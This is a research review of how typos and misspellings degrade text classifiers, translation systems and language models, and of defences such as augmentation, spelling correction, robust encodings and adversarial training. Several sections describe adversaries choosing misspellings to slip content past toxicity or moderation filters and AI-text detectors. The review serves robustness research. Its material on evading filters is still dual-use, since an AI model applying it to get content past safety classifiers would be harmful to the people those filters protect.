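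Coverage limits how much augmentation helps, as the abbreviations show. The training data contained 74% of the abbreviations in the Snips test, and the gap in intent accuracy disappeared. For ATIS, it contained 40%, and most of the gap remained.

Krone and colleagues also tried continuing BERT's general pretraining on text with 5% of words misspelled. If that worked, developers could harden one language model and reuse it for many tasks. The extra pretraining raised the slot score on misspelled text by 0.7 points on Snips and lowered it by 0.2 on ATIS. Augmenting the task's own training data raised the scores by 4.1 and 7.3 points, respectively.

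### A recent intent classifier

Research on new defences has declined since large language models arrived, which Sperduti and Moreo attribute to the cost of experimenting with these models, so controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are rare. In one of them, *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) fine-tuned Laya, an open model with 322 million parameters that chooses among options described in text, to recognise the intent of short requests in Portuguese and English.

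Brom applied random corruption to half the training items, using typos, swapped words, missing accents, lower case without punctuation, or a mixture of these. The main test used the mixture, with typos in 10% of words. In Portuguese, the model without noise training scored 96.4% on clean text and 93.0% on noisy text. Noise training raised the noisy score to 94.6%, recovering 1.6 of the 3.4 points lost to noise (47%), with no measurable loss on clean text. The gain in English was 0.8 points.

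These figures are averages over three training runs, but the typo gap is small and the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the Portuguese gain runs from 0.7 to 2.4 points, which corresponds to a recovered share of 21% to 71%. Typos seem to cause most of the damage in this mixture, since a similar fine-tuned model lost 2.9 points to typos alone and 3.4 to the mixture.

That isn't true of every task. When Brom fine-tuned Laya to detect fake news in Portuguese, typos lowered its score by 0.5 points and removing punctuation lowered it by 34.3, because the fake articles in the dataset used punctuation differently from the real ones. Training only on text without punctuation or capitals raised accuracy on such text from 60.6% to 93.1%, but lowered it on the original articles from 98.3% to 90.9%. A single score for "noisy text" can therefore hide which kind of noise did the harm, as in the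 Amazon averages, where capitals dominated.

### Chinese text that people typed or spoke

For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected noise by having people re-enter the test questions and sentences for four Chinese tasks. Chinese typists usually spell a word's sound in Latin letters, called pinyin, and choose the characters from a list of suggestions. The annotators who typed had to enter about 40 characters a minute and couldn't go back to correct anything. Others read the text aloud in their own accents for speech-recognition software to transcribe. The typed versions had errors in 17% to 19% of characters, and the spoken ones in 13% to 31%.

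Many of these errors replace a whole character or word, so they aren't character noise in the English sense. They are still a hard test of transfer, because the training noise was much simpler. Si and colleagues doubled the training data by adding copies in which they replaced random characters with others that sound the same. In a sample of the keyboard errors, 44% came from mistyped pinyin, which this method doesn't imitate.

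One task was to decide whether two customer questions mean the same thing. On pairs that did, keyboard errors lowered the accuracy of a Chinese version of RoBERTa from 78.92% to 42.75%, and augmentation raised it to 48.31%, a recovered share of 15%. But augmentation also lowered accuracy on pairs with different meanings, from 81.87% to 76.56%. The average of the two accuracies rose only from 62.31% to 62.44%, against 72.34% on clean text before augmentation, so the recovered share was about 1%. Nearly all the apparent gain came from the model answering "same meaning" more often. Testing a moderation filter on unsafe prompts alone could overstate the benefit of augmentation in the same way.

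A second model, MacBERT, did better than RoBERTa. It recovered 15% of the averaged accuracy with keyboard errors and 24% with speech errors, while RoBERTa recovered 8% with speech errors.

Augmentation lowered RoBERTa's reading comprehension score from 69.78 to 59.30 on clean questions and from 60.84 to 53.04 on noisy typed ones, a recovered share of −87%. The residual gap still shrank from 8.94 points to 6.26 because the clean score fell further than the noisy one.

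The effect of augmentation also depended on the tokenizer. On typed pairs with the same meaning, a BERT model with an ordinary Chinese tokenizer did not improve (49.63% before, 49.39% after), while a model whose tokenizer works from pinyin improved from 50.88% to 54.16%. Si and colleagues give these figures only for pairs with the same meaning, so part of that gain could again come from the model answering yes more often.

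### Augmentation against spelling correction

Two of these papers also tried correcting the text first. The table compares the recovered shares, using averaged accuracy for the paraphrase task.

| Task and test errors | Model | Augmentation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English, errors by website users | Translation model | 49% | 11% |
| Chinese paraphrases, keyboard errors | RoBERTa | 1% | −9% |
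| Chinese paraphrases, keyboard errors | MacBERT | 15% | −12% |
| Chinese reading comprehension, keyboard errors | RoBERTa | −87% | 0% |
| Chinese reading comprehension, keyboard errors | MacBERT | −24% | 0% |

Correcting typos rarely helped much. In Si and colleagues' two other tasks, where they didn't try augmentation, it recovered 9% of the loss from keyboard typos in turning questions into database queries and 18% in translating into English. Belinkov and Bisk had run their natural misspellings through Google's spell-checker before Google Translate, always accepting the first suggestion. This recovered 18% of the loss in French and 32% in German, but in Czech it made the translations worse (−8%), probably because a misspelled Czech word often has several plausible corrections with different grammatical endings.

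Náplava and colleagues found, however, that correction worked better than augmentation for grammatical analysis and name recognition. They attribute this to small training sets, because a model with few examples struggles to learn the task and the errors together, while a corrector can learn about errors from other data. The reading-comprehension result is consistent with this explanation, since the model had fewer than 9,000 original training questions, but the Amazon results show that augmentation can also work well for a labelling task. Developers would have to compare the two methods on their own data.

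### From average scores to actual use

Comparing two models that differ only in their training noise is a sound way to measure how augmentation affects average accuracy. The result applies to the kind and amount of noise in the test, and that noise often resembles the training noise more closely than real typos do. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022), a paper on search, generated its training and test typos with the same software library because no large collection of real misspelled questions existed. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (2024) added a test with real typos, but the test contained only 60 queries.

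A small average loss in accuracy can also matter more than it appears to. Many systems act automatically when a classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold and send the remaining cases to a person. Brom repeatedly set such thresholds on samples of clean text so that automatic decisions would be at least 95% accurate. On text with typos or the mixture, the fine-tuned Laya missed that target for 95% to 100% of the thresholds in 11 of 12 conditions, although its accuracy fell by only 2.4 to 5.7 points. Brom recommends setting the threshold on text with the same noise as the incoming messages.

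Average accuracy also does not indicate worst-case accuracy. Random typos in a tenth of the words lowered the fine-tuned model's accuracy on Portuguese requests by about 3 points. When Brom instead searched for the most damaging single typo in each request, those typos changed 27.5% of the model's decisions.

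## Tests in which an opponent chooses the misspelling

Chosen typos harmed Brom's classifier far more than random ones did because an opponent needs only one misspelling that works. Someone trying to get an insult past a toxicity classifier, for example, can discard every misspelling that fails. Researchers who study such attacks therefore try to measure worst-case accuracy instead of average accuracy. Training on random typos has improved worst-case accuracy very little.

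### From the average to the worst case

If a filter failed on 4% of randomly misspelled inputs, and each attempt independently had that chance of success, an opponent would have about a 56% chance of finding a failure within 20 attempts (1 − 0.96²⁰) and about a 98% chance within 100.

Real failures are correlated. If a film review says "dull" once and otherwise describes the plot, its classification depends on that word, and many different typos in it will cause a mistake. A review that repeats its verdict five times may survive any single typo. Each input therefore has its own failure probability p, and the chance that k random attempts find a failure, averaged over all inputs, is

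$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^k\big]$$

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this formula for language models that get several attempts at a problem, but it applies equally to repeated attempts to fool a classifier. The average failure rate is 4% in every row below.

| How failures are spread over the inputs | Inputs on which 20 random attempts find a failure |
|---|---|
| Every input fails on 4% of its misspellings | 56% |
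| Failure rates range evenly from 0% to 8% | 51% |
| Failure rates vary widely, and two attempts on the same input have a correlation of 0.2 | 26% |
| A fifth of inputs fail on 20% of their misspellings, the rest on none | 20% |
| 4% of inputs fail on all their misspellings, the rest on none | 4% |

(The second row uses a formula from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), and the third uses the beta distribution, as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) does for repeated attempts.)

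Because (1 − p)ᵏ is a convex function of p, differences between inputs can only lower the share on which the filter fails, so 56% is the most that 20 random attempts can achieve at this average. Later attempts defeat the filter on fewer new inputs than early ones because the fragile inputs have already failed. The average accuracy is 96% in every row, so a developer can't use it to work out which row describes the filter. An opponent who tried every misspelling would defeat the filter on all inputs in the first row and on only 4% in the last. Opponents who use the classifier's scores to guide their search can do better than random attempts.

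*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) provides a real example, although its attacks insert sentences instead of typos. Khan and P trained Laya, the open model that Brom also fine-tuned, on attacked text and then attacked it with 34 new strings. On average, each string succeeded on 5% of inputs. Choosing the best string for each input raised the success rate to 58%, more than ten times as high. If the strings had succeeded independently, the rate would have been about 83%, so they clearly tended to succeed on the same inputs.

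### One or two chosen typos

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, made the first of two comparisons that shaped later research. They fine-tuned BERT to label movie reviews as positive or negative. Their opponent could swap two adjacent letters, drop a letter, insert one or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, and it could not alter very common words or words of fewer than four letters.

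For one typo per review, the attacker tried the allowed edits until one changed the prediction or none remained. For two, the attacker kept the most damaging first edit and then looked for a second. This method can miss the most damaging pair, so the true worst-case accuracy with two typos may be lower than the reported figures.

They tested two forms of training. For augmentation, they added one randomly misspelled copy of each example (λ = 1/2). For adversarial training, they repeatedly added misspelled examples that the current model got wrong, until its accuracy under attack stopped improving. They compared both with programs that correct the text before it reaches BERT. The recovered shares are calculated from their scores.

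| Defence | Clean accuracy | One chosen typo | Two chosen typos | Recovered share, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 | – |
| Augmentation | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 | −11% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 | 3% |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 48% |
| Word recogniser, unknown words left alone | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 | 50% |
| Word recogniser, second recogniser for unknown words | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 61% |
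| Word recogniser, unknown words replaced by "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 | 66% |

A single typo chosen to fool the model made BERT less accurate than random guessing, and augmentation lowered its accuracy slightly further. By contrast, Krone and colleagues recovered 80% to 85% of the loss on slot labelling, using human misspellings that were not chosen to fool the model.

The results for separate edit types help explain the failure. Augmentation recovered 16% of the loss when the opponent could only swap letters, 11% for dropped letters and 9% for keyboard errors, but it lowered accuracy on insertions from 46.2% to 43.6%. Insertions give the opponent the most options, because any of 26 letters can go into each gap. An opponent who may use every edit type will pick whichever works, so a modest improvement on swaps helps little if insertions still succeed.

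Pruthi and colleagues also observed that both trained models had low error on their training data but did not generalise to attacks on new words. People still recognised the original sentiment in 48 of 50 reviews that fooled the model, so the typos had not destroyed the meaning.

### Fewer inputs for the opponent to choose from

The word recogniser is a separate network that reads the whole misspelled sentence and predicts the intended words. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, so "beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same representation. With the "a" rule, BERT's accuracy when an opponent chose the swaps was 88.3%, the same as on clean text.

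A recogniser that replaced unknown words with "a" was a better defence than the most accurate recogniser, which passed unknown words to a second recogniser. It got 10.6% of words wrong, against 6.9%, but gave the classifier a higher worst-case accuracy, 75.0% against 73.0%. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. They misspell one word of a sentence in every allowed way, count the different inputs that reach the classifier, and divide by the number of misspellings. A lower sensitivity leaves the opponent fewer distinct inputs to try. For BERT, the sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser left unknown words alone, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the "a" rule.

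Models that read whole words lost less accuracy than models that read pieces of words. When the opponent chose one typo, an older word-level network fell from 79.2% to 58.6%, a loss of 20.6 points. A similar character-level network lost 37.7 points, and BERT, which uses a subword tokenizer, lost 44.5. The word-level network treats all unknown strings alike, so the opponent can do little more than remove a word. In the other two models, almost every misspelling produces a different input, which gives the opponent more options.

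Replacing unknown words can lower accuracy on clean text. Pruthi and colleagues also tried 200 examples of paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. One typo chosen by the opponent lowered BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 60.0%, and two lowered it to 31.0%. The "a" rule kept accuracy at 82.5% with either one or two typos, but it reduced clean accuracy to 84.0% because it overwrote some correctly spelled names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not reduce clean accuracy, and it kept accuracy at 84.5% with one typo and 81.5% with two. They did not test augmentation on this task.

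### A chosen typo in every word

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) gave the opponent far more freedom. The opponent could insert, delete or substitute one letter, or swap two, in every word, provided the word's first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 allowed versions. The average movie review has about 10⁹⁷, compared with 5 million when the opponent may misspell only two words.

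The tests covered six public tasks: sentiment classification, two kinds of paraphrase detection, two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, and a test of whether a sentence answers a question. The augmented BERT trained on four randomly misspelled copies of each example. The table shows averages over the six tasks, and the recovered shares are calculated from those averages.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Chosen typo in every word | Recovered share |
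|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 | at most 6.6 | – |
| Augmentation | 83.1 | at most 12.2 | 7% |
| Word recogniser with the "a" rule | 78.2 | at most 35.3 | 36% |
| Robust encodings | 76.1 | 71.3 | 81% |

The first three worst-case scores are upper limits because Jones and colleagues could search only a tiny fraction of the misspellings, so the shares for augmentation and the word recogniser are approximate. The score for robust encodings is exact, except that they counted a handful of examples as failures because checking them would have taken too long.

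Augmentation raised accuracy under attack by 8 to 15 points on four tasks but lowered it from 10.0% to 1.0% on one of the paraphrase tasks.

### How robust encodings work

The method replaces every word with a code before the text reaches the classifier. The codes are designed so that a word and its misspellings usually get the same one.

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of English.
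2. Link any two words that share a possible typo. For example, "at" with an added u and "aunt" without its n both give "aut".
3. Sort the words into clusters, using the links, and give each cluster one code. The code is the cluster's most frequent word, so that BERT can still read the result.
4. Give each misspelling outside the list the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. The string "aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or "abet", so it gets the code for "at".
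5. Give any string that isn't a possible typo of a listed word a special "unknown" code.
6. Fine-tune BERT on encoded text, and encode every new input in the same way.

Step 3 involves a compromise. If all linked words share a code, almost no typo can change the input, but even words with no typo in common, such as "at" and "about", can end up with the same code through a chain of links. If each word has its own code, the classifier keeps all its information but typos can change the code again. Jones and colleagues start with separate words and merge clusters for as long as merging increases

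$$\Phi = \gamma\,\mathrm{Fid} + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}$$

Stab, for stability, is minus the average number of codes that a word's typos can produce, with words weighted by frequency. Fid, for fidelity, falls when words share a code. Merging two words that each had their own code, with frequencies a and b, lowers Fid by 2ab/(a + b). The drop is 0.005 if each word makes up 0.5% of the text, but only 0.0018 if one makes up 0.9% and the other 0.1%. Confusing a rare word with a common one does less harm because the classifier can treat the code as the common word and usually be right.

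They set γ to 0.3, which gave the best worst-case accuracy on held-out movie reviews. Raising γ improved clean accuracy but widened the gap between clean and worst-case accuracy, so worst-case accuracy first rose and then fell.

The guarantee comes from checking every encoded version of a test sentence. For each word, a program lists the codes that its allowed misspellings can produce. If one word has two possible codes, another has three and the rest have one each, the sentence has six encoded versions, however many misspellings it has. The program runs the classifier on all six, and if every answer is correct, no allowed misspelling can cause a mistake. Most sentences in the two datasets at either end of the range had fewer than nine versions. There was only one version for 66% of movie reviews and 25% of examples in the least stable task, so allowed misspellings could not affect the result.

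The encodings lower accuracy on clean text by 10.1 points on average. The loss ranged from 3.9 points on one paraphrase task to 15.5 on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, a task that often depends on exact wording. If all mistakes mattered equally, the encodings would give better overall accuracy than undefended BERT only if opponents attacked more than about one input in seven.

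The guarantee lowers clean accuracy less when the range of attacks is narrower. When the opponent could only rearrange the letters inside words, BERT's average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 15.7%. Codes built for this case rely on the first letter, the last letter and the sorted letters between them, none of which the opponent can change. With these codes, clean and worst-case accuracy were both 81.4%, which is 4.8 points below BERT's clean accuracy without them.

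The guarantee covers only the edits that the designers allowed for. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that word recognisers and robust encodings work only if the opponent keeps to strict limits, which exclude simple changes such as adding or removing a space. Relaxing one limit could raise the attack's success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

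### Training on the worst typo found

The poor results for adversarial training in 2019 leave open whether a better choice of training typos would help. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) tested a recent version of adversarial training for models with little training data. They used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of parameters.

Their basic method adds noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens. It uses the gradient to find the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then moves every number by 0.0001 in that direction. This resembles the small numerical noise in Bishop's analysis, except that the direction is chosen to increase the loss.

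Cohen and colleagues found that most word edits left a sentence inside the region that this noise covers, while many character edits moved it outside. They attribute the difference to words splitting into several tokens. Their evidence is mainly a two-dimensional plot of sentence embeddings, which can distort the distances between them. The accuracy figures below are more convincing, because they show that embedding noise made almost no difference to accuracy on typos.

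They therefore added a search over real misspellings. For each training example, the method picks one type of edit at random, lists the results of applying it at every position, and trains on the variant z that maximises

$$\langle g,\; E(z)-E(x)\rangle$$

Here E(x) is the embedding of the clean sentence and E(z) is the embedding of the misspelled one, so the product estimates how much the typo would raise the loss. One gradient is enough to rank all the candidates. But the estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and the search was used because typos cause large ones, so the chosen variant may not be the one that raises the loss most.

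Cohen and colleagues trained a model to identify how two words are related, using 1,000 clean examples. A typo does a lot of damage in this task because there is hardly any context.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 68.5 |
| Random embedding noise | 89.1 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 69.4 |
| Worst-direction embedding noise | 89.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
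| The same, plus the chosen typos | 89.6 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 72.5 |

The chosen typos recovered 15% to 19% of the loss, while worst-direction noise alone recovered about 1%. With LoRA, the fine-tuning method in this test, each training step took 47% longer than in ordinary training.

The test typos do not appear to have been chosen to fool the model, so the scores are not worst-case accuracy. The comparison also has no model trained on randomly chosen typos, so some or all of the improvement could come from seeing typos at all rather than from the search.

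For question answering, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write altered versions of each training example and trained the model on the version with the highest loss. With 200 examples about tweets, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on text with deleted letters from 51.6 to 65.6, a gain equal to 85% of the original gap between clean and misspelled text. Most of the gain came from the model getting better at answering questions in general. Its score on clean text rose almost as much, from 68.1 to 80.8, so the gap only shrank from 16.5 points to 15.3.

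Other experiments suggest that training against one kind of attack transfers poorly to character edits. Khan and P fine-tuned Laya on inserted instructions, leaked labels, character noise and irrelevant text. This reduced the success rate of new sentence attacks from 33% to 3%, but that of character edits only from 25% to 20%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that existing methods of adversarial training against word replacements increased the success of character attacks by 3.32 points.

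### Measuring the tampering

Developers can give a classifier a measure of how unusual the spelling is, instead of training it to ignore typos. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Modeling the Attack*, which tested detectors of AI-written text against an opponent who edits machine-written text to pass it off as human. They used 1,087 human texts based on news headlines and 14,131 texts from 13 language models.

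Both detectors use ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. The first was trained on the original texts plus edited copies of the AI-written ones. For the second, a program converts the text to a standard form, undoing common kinds of tampering, and measures how far the original differs from the result, for example by counting changed letters and comparing vocabulary and meaning. The detector receives these measurements together with the text.

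The scores are the percentage of AI-written texts caught at a threshold that flags 1% of human texts.

| Edits | Adversarial training | Measured differences |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | 84.3 | 97.6 |
| Inserted letters | 70.5 | 95.5 |
| Swapped letters | 73.5 | 97.9 |
| Keyboard typos | 70.0 | 94.8 |
| Mixture of character edits | 59.3 | 91.2 |

Without any defence, ModernBERT caught 94.3% on clean text. Teja and colleagues don't report how the undefended model did on the edited text, so we can't tell how much of the lost detection the defences recovered. Measured differences gave the best result in every row, but the margins are uncertain because only a tenth of the data was used for testing. That tenth held about 109 human texts, so a false-positive rate of 1% means that about one was wrongly flagged.

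The first detector was trained on misspelled AI-written texts but no misspelled human ones, so it could learn that typos are themselves a sign of AI. A detector that receives a direct measurement of the typos could learn this even more easily. A detector that learned this would catch edited AI text very well but also flag human writing that contains careless typos as AI-written. Reporting false positives separately for human writing with typos would show whether this happens.

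The edits in this comparison were also fixed in advance, although the paper describes its opponent as maximally informed. An opponent who knew about the measurements could look for edits that keep those measurements small. Teja and colleagues list such attacks among the tests their method still needs.

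## Language models fine-tuned on noisy instructions

The classifiers in the experiments so far each learned one task, while a general language model handles many tasks that users describe in the prompt. Developers usually build one by training a base model to predict the next token in a very large collection of text, then fine-tuning it on instructions paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. They could add typos during instruction tuning by misspelling the instructions and leaving the answers unchanged. How much this can help depends on how much typos harm models fine-tuned without them.

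### How much typos harm released models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested nine open models in base and instruction-tuned versions. Their typo generator imitates typing on each language's keyboard by hitting neighbouring keys, dropping letters, and swapping letters typed by different hands. It leaves numbers unchanged. A rate of 10% means one typo for every ten words. The typos were in the questions, not in the task instructions.

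At that rate, the instruction-tuned models lost the following shares of their clean scores, averaged over five tasks and up to 12 languages.

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4 and 12 billion parameters) | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

The effect of typos varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The Qwen models' scores barely changed when they had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On school mathematics problems in several languages, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 at a typo rate of 40%. Solving such a problem takes several steps, so misreading one word early on can make every later step wrong.

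Instruction tuning raised scores on clean text but left the models about as sensitive to typos as before, and sometimes more so. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced 10% of characters at random. On a scale from 0 to about 0.69, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B shifted by 0.266 in the base version and 0.318 in the instruction-tuned one. For Llama 2 7B, the shifts were 0.241 and 0.262. Zhao and colleagues found that adding one, three or five solved examples to the prompt hardly changed the drop in scores from clean to misspelled text.

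The source of the typos can matter as much as their number. These are the mathematics scores of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B with three kinds of typo:

| Typo rate | Random letters | Edits from Wikipedia's history | Imitated keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models cope better with realistic typos because they saw similar ones in their training data. That may be part of the reason, but the keyboard generator also leaves numbers unchanged. If the other two methods can alter numbers, some of those problems no longer have the same answer. The Wikipedia edits also replace some words with others that have a different meaning. On the sentence-inference task, where numbers presumably matter less, scores for the three kinds of typo were within two points of each other at both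 10% and 40%.

The effect also varies by language. At a 10% rate, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian but gained 2.0% in English, and the Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in French, German or Russian, so Zhao and colleagues aren't quite right to describe English as consistently the most robust language. Still, anyone who tests only in English will probably underestimate the damage in other languages.

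### Robustness that nobody trained for

Older translation models were much more fragile. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared a conventional model for a single language pair with larger multilingual models and language models. They scored translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality, while adding typos to a growing share of the words. A straight line fitted to the results estimates how many points each model would lose if every word had an error. For swapped letters in English text translated into French, the results were:

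| Model | Clean score | Estimated loss with a swap in every word |
|---|---|---|
| OPUS, 233 million parameters | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| NLLB, 3.3 billion | 88.1 | 21.8 |
| TowerInstruct, 7 billion | 88.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-3.5, size unpublished | 88.8 | 4.5 |

The clean scores are almost the same, so they don't show the difference in robustness. None of the three open models was trained specifically to resist typos.

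Model size doesn't explain the difference well. Peters and Martins added two multilingual models of nearly equal size, NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters and M2M with 1.2 billion. The NLLB model resisted swaps about as well as its 3.3-billion-parameter version, while M2M did nearly as badly as OPUS. Something in the training data or procedure must matter, but they don't identify what.

The ranking was the same on real tweets, which were compared with manually cleaned versions. In English-to-German translation, the tweets' original spelling lowered an automatic quality estimate by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for TowerInstruct and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

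A robust model also benefits less from a defence. Correcting the text first raised OPUS's score by more than 40 points when at least half the words had errors, but it made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. Augmentation should also help robust models less. The experiments below all used open models released by 2025, and newer systems may be more robust and so benefit less.

### Continued training on noisy text

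Tao and colleagues took nine language models and trained their upper layers further on text with character noise. They then compared each model's predictions for the next token after a clean text and after its corrupted copy. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M as their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

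The divergence is 0 when the predictions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have nothing in common. At 10% character noise, the further training reduced the average divergence from 0.30 to 0.17. For a model choosing between only two tokens, the divergence is 0.30 if typos lower the probability of the first token from 90% to 17%, and 0.17 if they lower it to 36%.

That is a large improvement, but it may not come from the typos in the training text. When Tao and colleagues trained six models on text with word errors instead, the divergence under character noise also fell to 0.17. But in their sentence-embedding models, training on character noise helped only with character noise. Any further training might have produced part of the effect, and the comparison can't rule this out because the baseline had none. Models trained for just as long on clean text would have been a better control.

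Like the residual gap, divergence can fall without any real benefit, for example if the model's output depends less on its input. In one of the paper's failed experiments, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of finished models on pairs of clean and misspelled text. This improved the noise measure but reduced accuracy on actual tasks to nearly zero.

Accuracy is therefore the better test, and they measured it with a proper control. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to label news topics and the sentiment of film reviews, once on clean inputs and once with character noise in some of the inputs. Each cell gives accuracy after clean training, then after noisy training.

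| Model and task | Clean text | 5% noise | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news topics | 67 → 68 | 68 → 65 | 67 → 69 | 62 → 67 | 46 → 59 |
| 1.5B, sentiment | 90 → 87 | 85 → 83 | 79 → 77 | 71 → 68 | 57 → 62 |
| 7B, news topics | 76 → 72 | 78 → 73 | 76 → 73 | 76 → 71 | 61 → 66 |
| 7B, sentiment | 91 → 91 | 88 → 89 | 83 → 88 | 71 → 77 | 55 → 74 |

The paper highlights the last row, where accuracy rose by 5, 6 and 19 percentage points (printed as percentages in the paper) at 10%, 20% and 30% noise, and clean accuracy stayed the same. The recovered shares are 63%, 30% and 53%, which would be a good result if it were typical.

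In two of the four rows, noisy training lowered clean accuracy by 3 or 4 points and helped only at 30% noise. Averaged over all four rows, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raised accuracy by 0.5 points at 10% noise, 0.75 at 20% and 10.5 at 30%. At 5% noise, the lightest level tested, the model trained on noise did worse in three of the four rows. Even the control models' accuracy rises and falls by a point or two between neighbouring noise levels, so the small differences may be due to chance.

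These noise rates are per character, so the share of words affected is much higher. At 30%, only about one in six five-letter words stays intact (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and even 5% is probably heavier than ordinary phone typing. Noisy training helped reliably only on text that most people would struggle to read.

Tao and colleagues conclude that robustness has to come from the original fine-tuning and that developers can't add it to a finished model. Their evidence is weaker than the near-total collapse suggests. When they lowered the learning rate to a tenth, so that each training step changed the model less, clean accuracy did not collapse and sentiment accuracy rose by 5 to 8 points. They call that gain marginal, but it is about as large as the gains of 5 and 6 points they present as a success. The 7B model they fine-tuned successfully was also already a finished, instruction-tuned model. Their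 evidence that the benefit depended on the starting model is more convincing. Models whose most likely next token already stayed the same on more than 60% of inputs at 10% noise didn't improve, while those below 50% gained 7 to 16 points on that measure.

### Noisy instructions with correct answers

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) report the largest experiment on instruction tuning itself in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*. They fine-tuned four base models on 122,806 instructions with answers from three public collections. In separate runs, they altered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructions and left the answers and any accompanying text unchanged.

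Misspelling was one of six alterations, all used equally often, and it put a typo in a quarter of the instruction's words. The other five were deleting common function words, deleting words at random, shuffling words, replacing words, and inserting extra ones. Even when every instruction was altered, only a sixth contained typos, and roughly 4% of all instruction words were misspelled.

The table compares models trained on unaltered instructions with models trained on fully altered ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks that the models worked through step by step. "Noisy" means every test instruction had one of the six alterations. The recovered shares are calculated from the paper's scores.

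| Model and test | Clean training: clean, noisy | Noisy training: clean, noisy | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 74.3, 68.9 | 74.3, 69.2 | 6% |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 65.8, 60.7 | 66.0, 61.2 | 10% |
| Llama 70B, MMLU | 78.1, 71.4 | 78.6, 72.8 | 21% |
| Qwen 72B, MMLU | 85.8, 80.5 | 85.8, 80.6 | 2% |
| Qwen 7B, BBH | 66.8, 50.6 | 66.6, 53.8 | 20% |
| Llama 8B, BBH | 63.0, 56.5 | 66.2, 56.8 | 5% |
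| Llama 70B, BBH | 81.8, 70.1 | 81.7, 70.8 | 6% |
| Qwen 72B, BBH | 83.8, 70.8 | 83.6, 70.8 | 0% |

Noisy training didn't meaningfully lower clean scores, but it didn't help much either. The noisy scores have standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.1 points over three runs, so most of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

The 3.2-point gain for Qwen 7B on BBH is clearly larger than that, but the noise mostly prevented damage that ordinary instruction tuning would have done. The base model scored 54.9 on the noisy test before any instruction tuning, 50.6 after training on clean instructions, and 53.8 after training on noisy ones. The advantage disappeared when the same model had to answer without working through the steps, with scores of 43.2 after clean training and 42.1 after noisy training.

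Part of the gap was probably impossible to recover. One BBH question lost the words "sentence" and "order" and became "Which has the correct adjective", and training can't reliably teach a model to work out the original question from that. A typo usually leaves the question readable, so typos alone might have given a better result, but Alajrami and colleagues didn't report separate scores for misspelled instructions.

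The school mathematics scores after fine-tuning on noisy instructions are hard to believe. Qwen 7B scored 80.6 with no altered instructions, 12.6 with a quarter altered and 44.6 with all of them altered. The two noisy scores rise roughly in proportion to the share of altered instructions, which looks more like a scoring error than an effect of noise.

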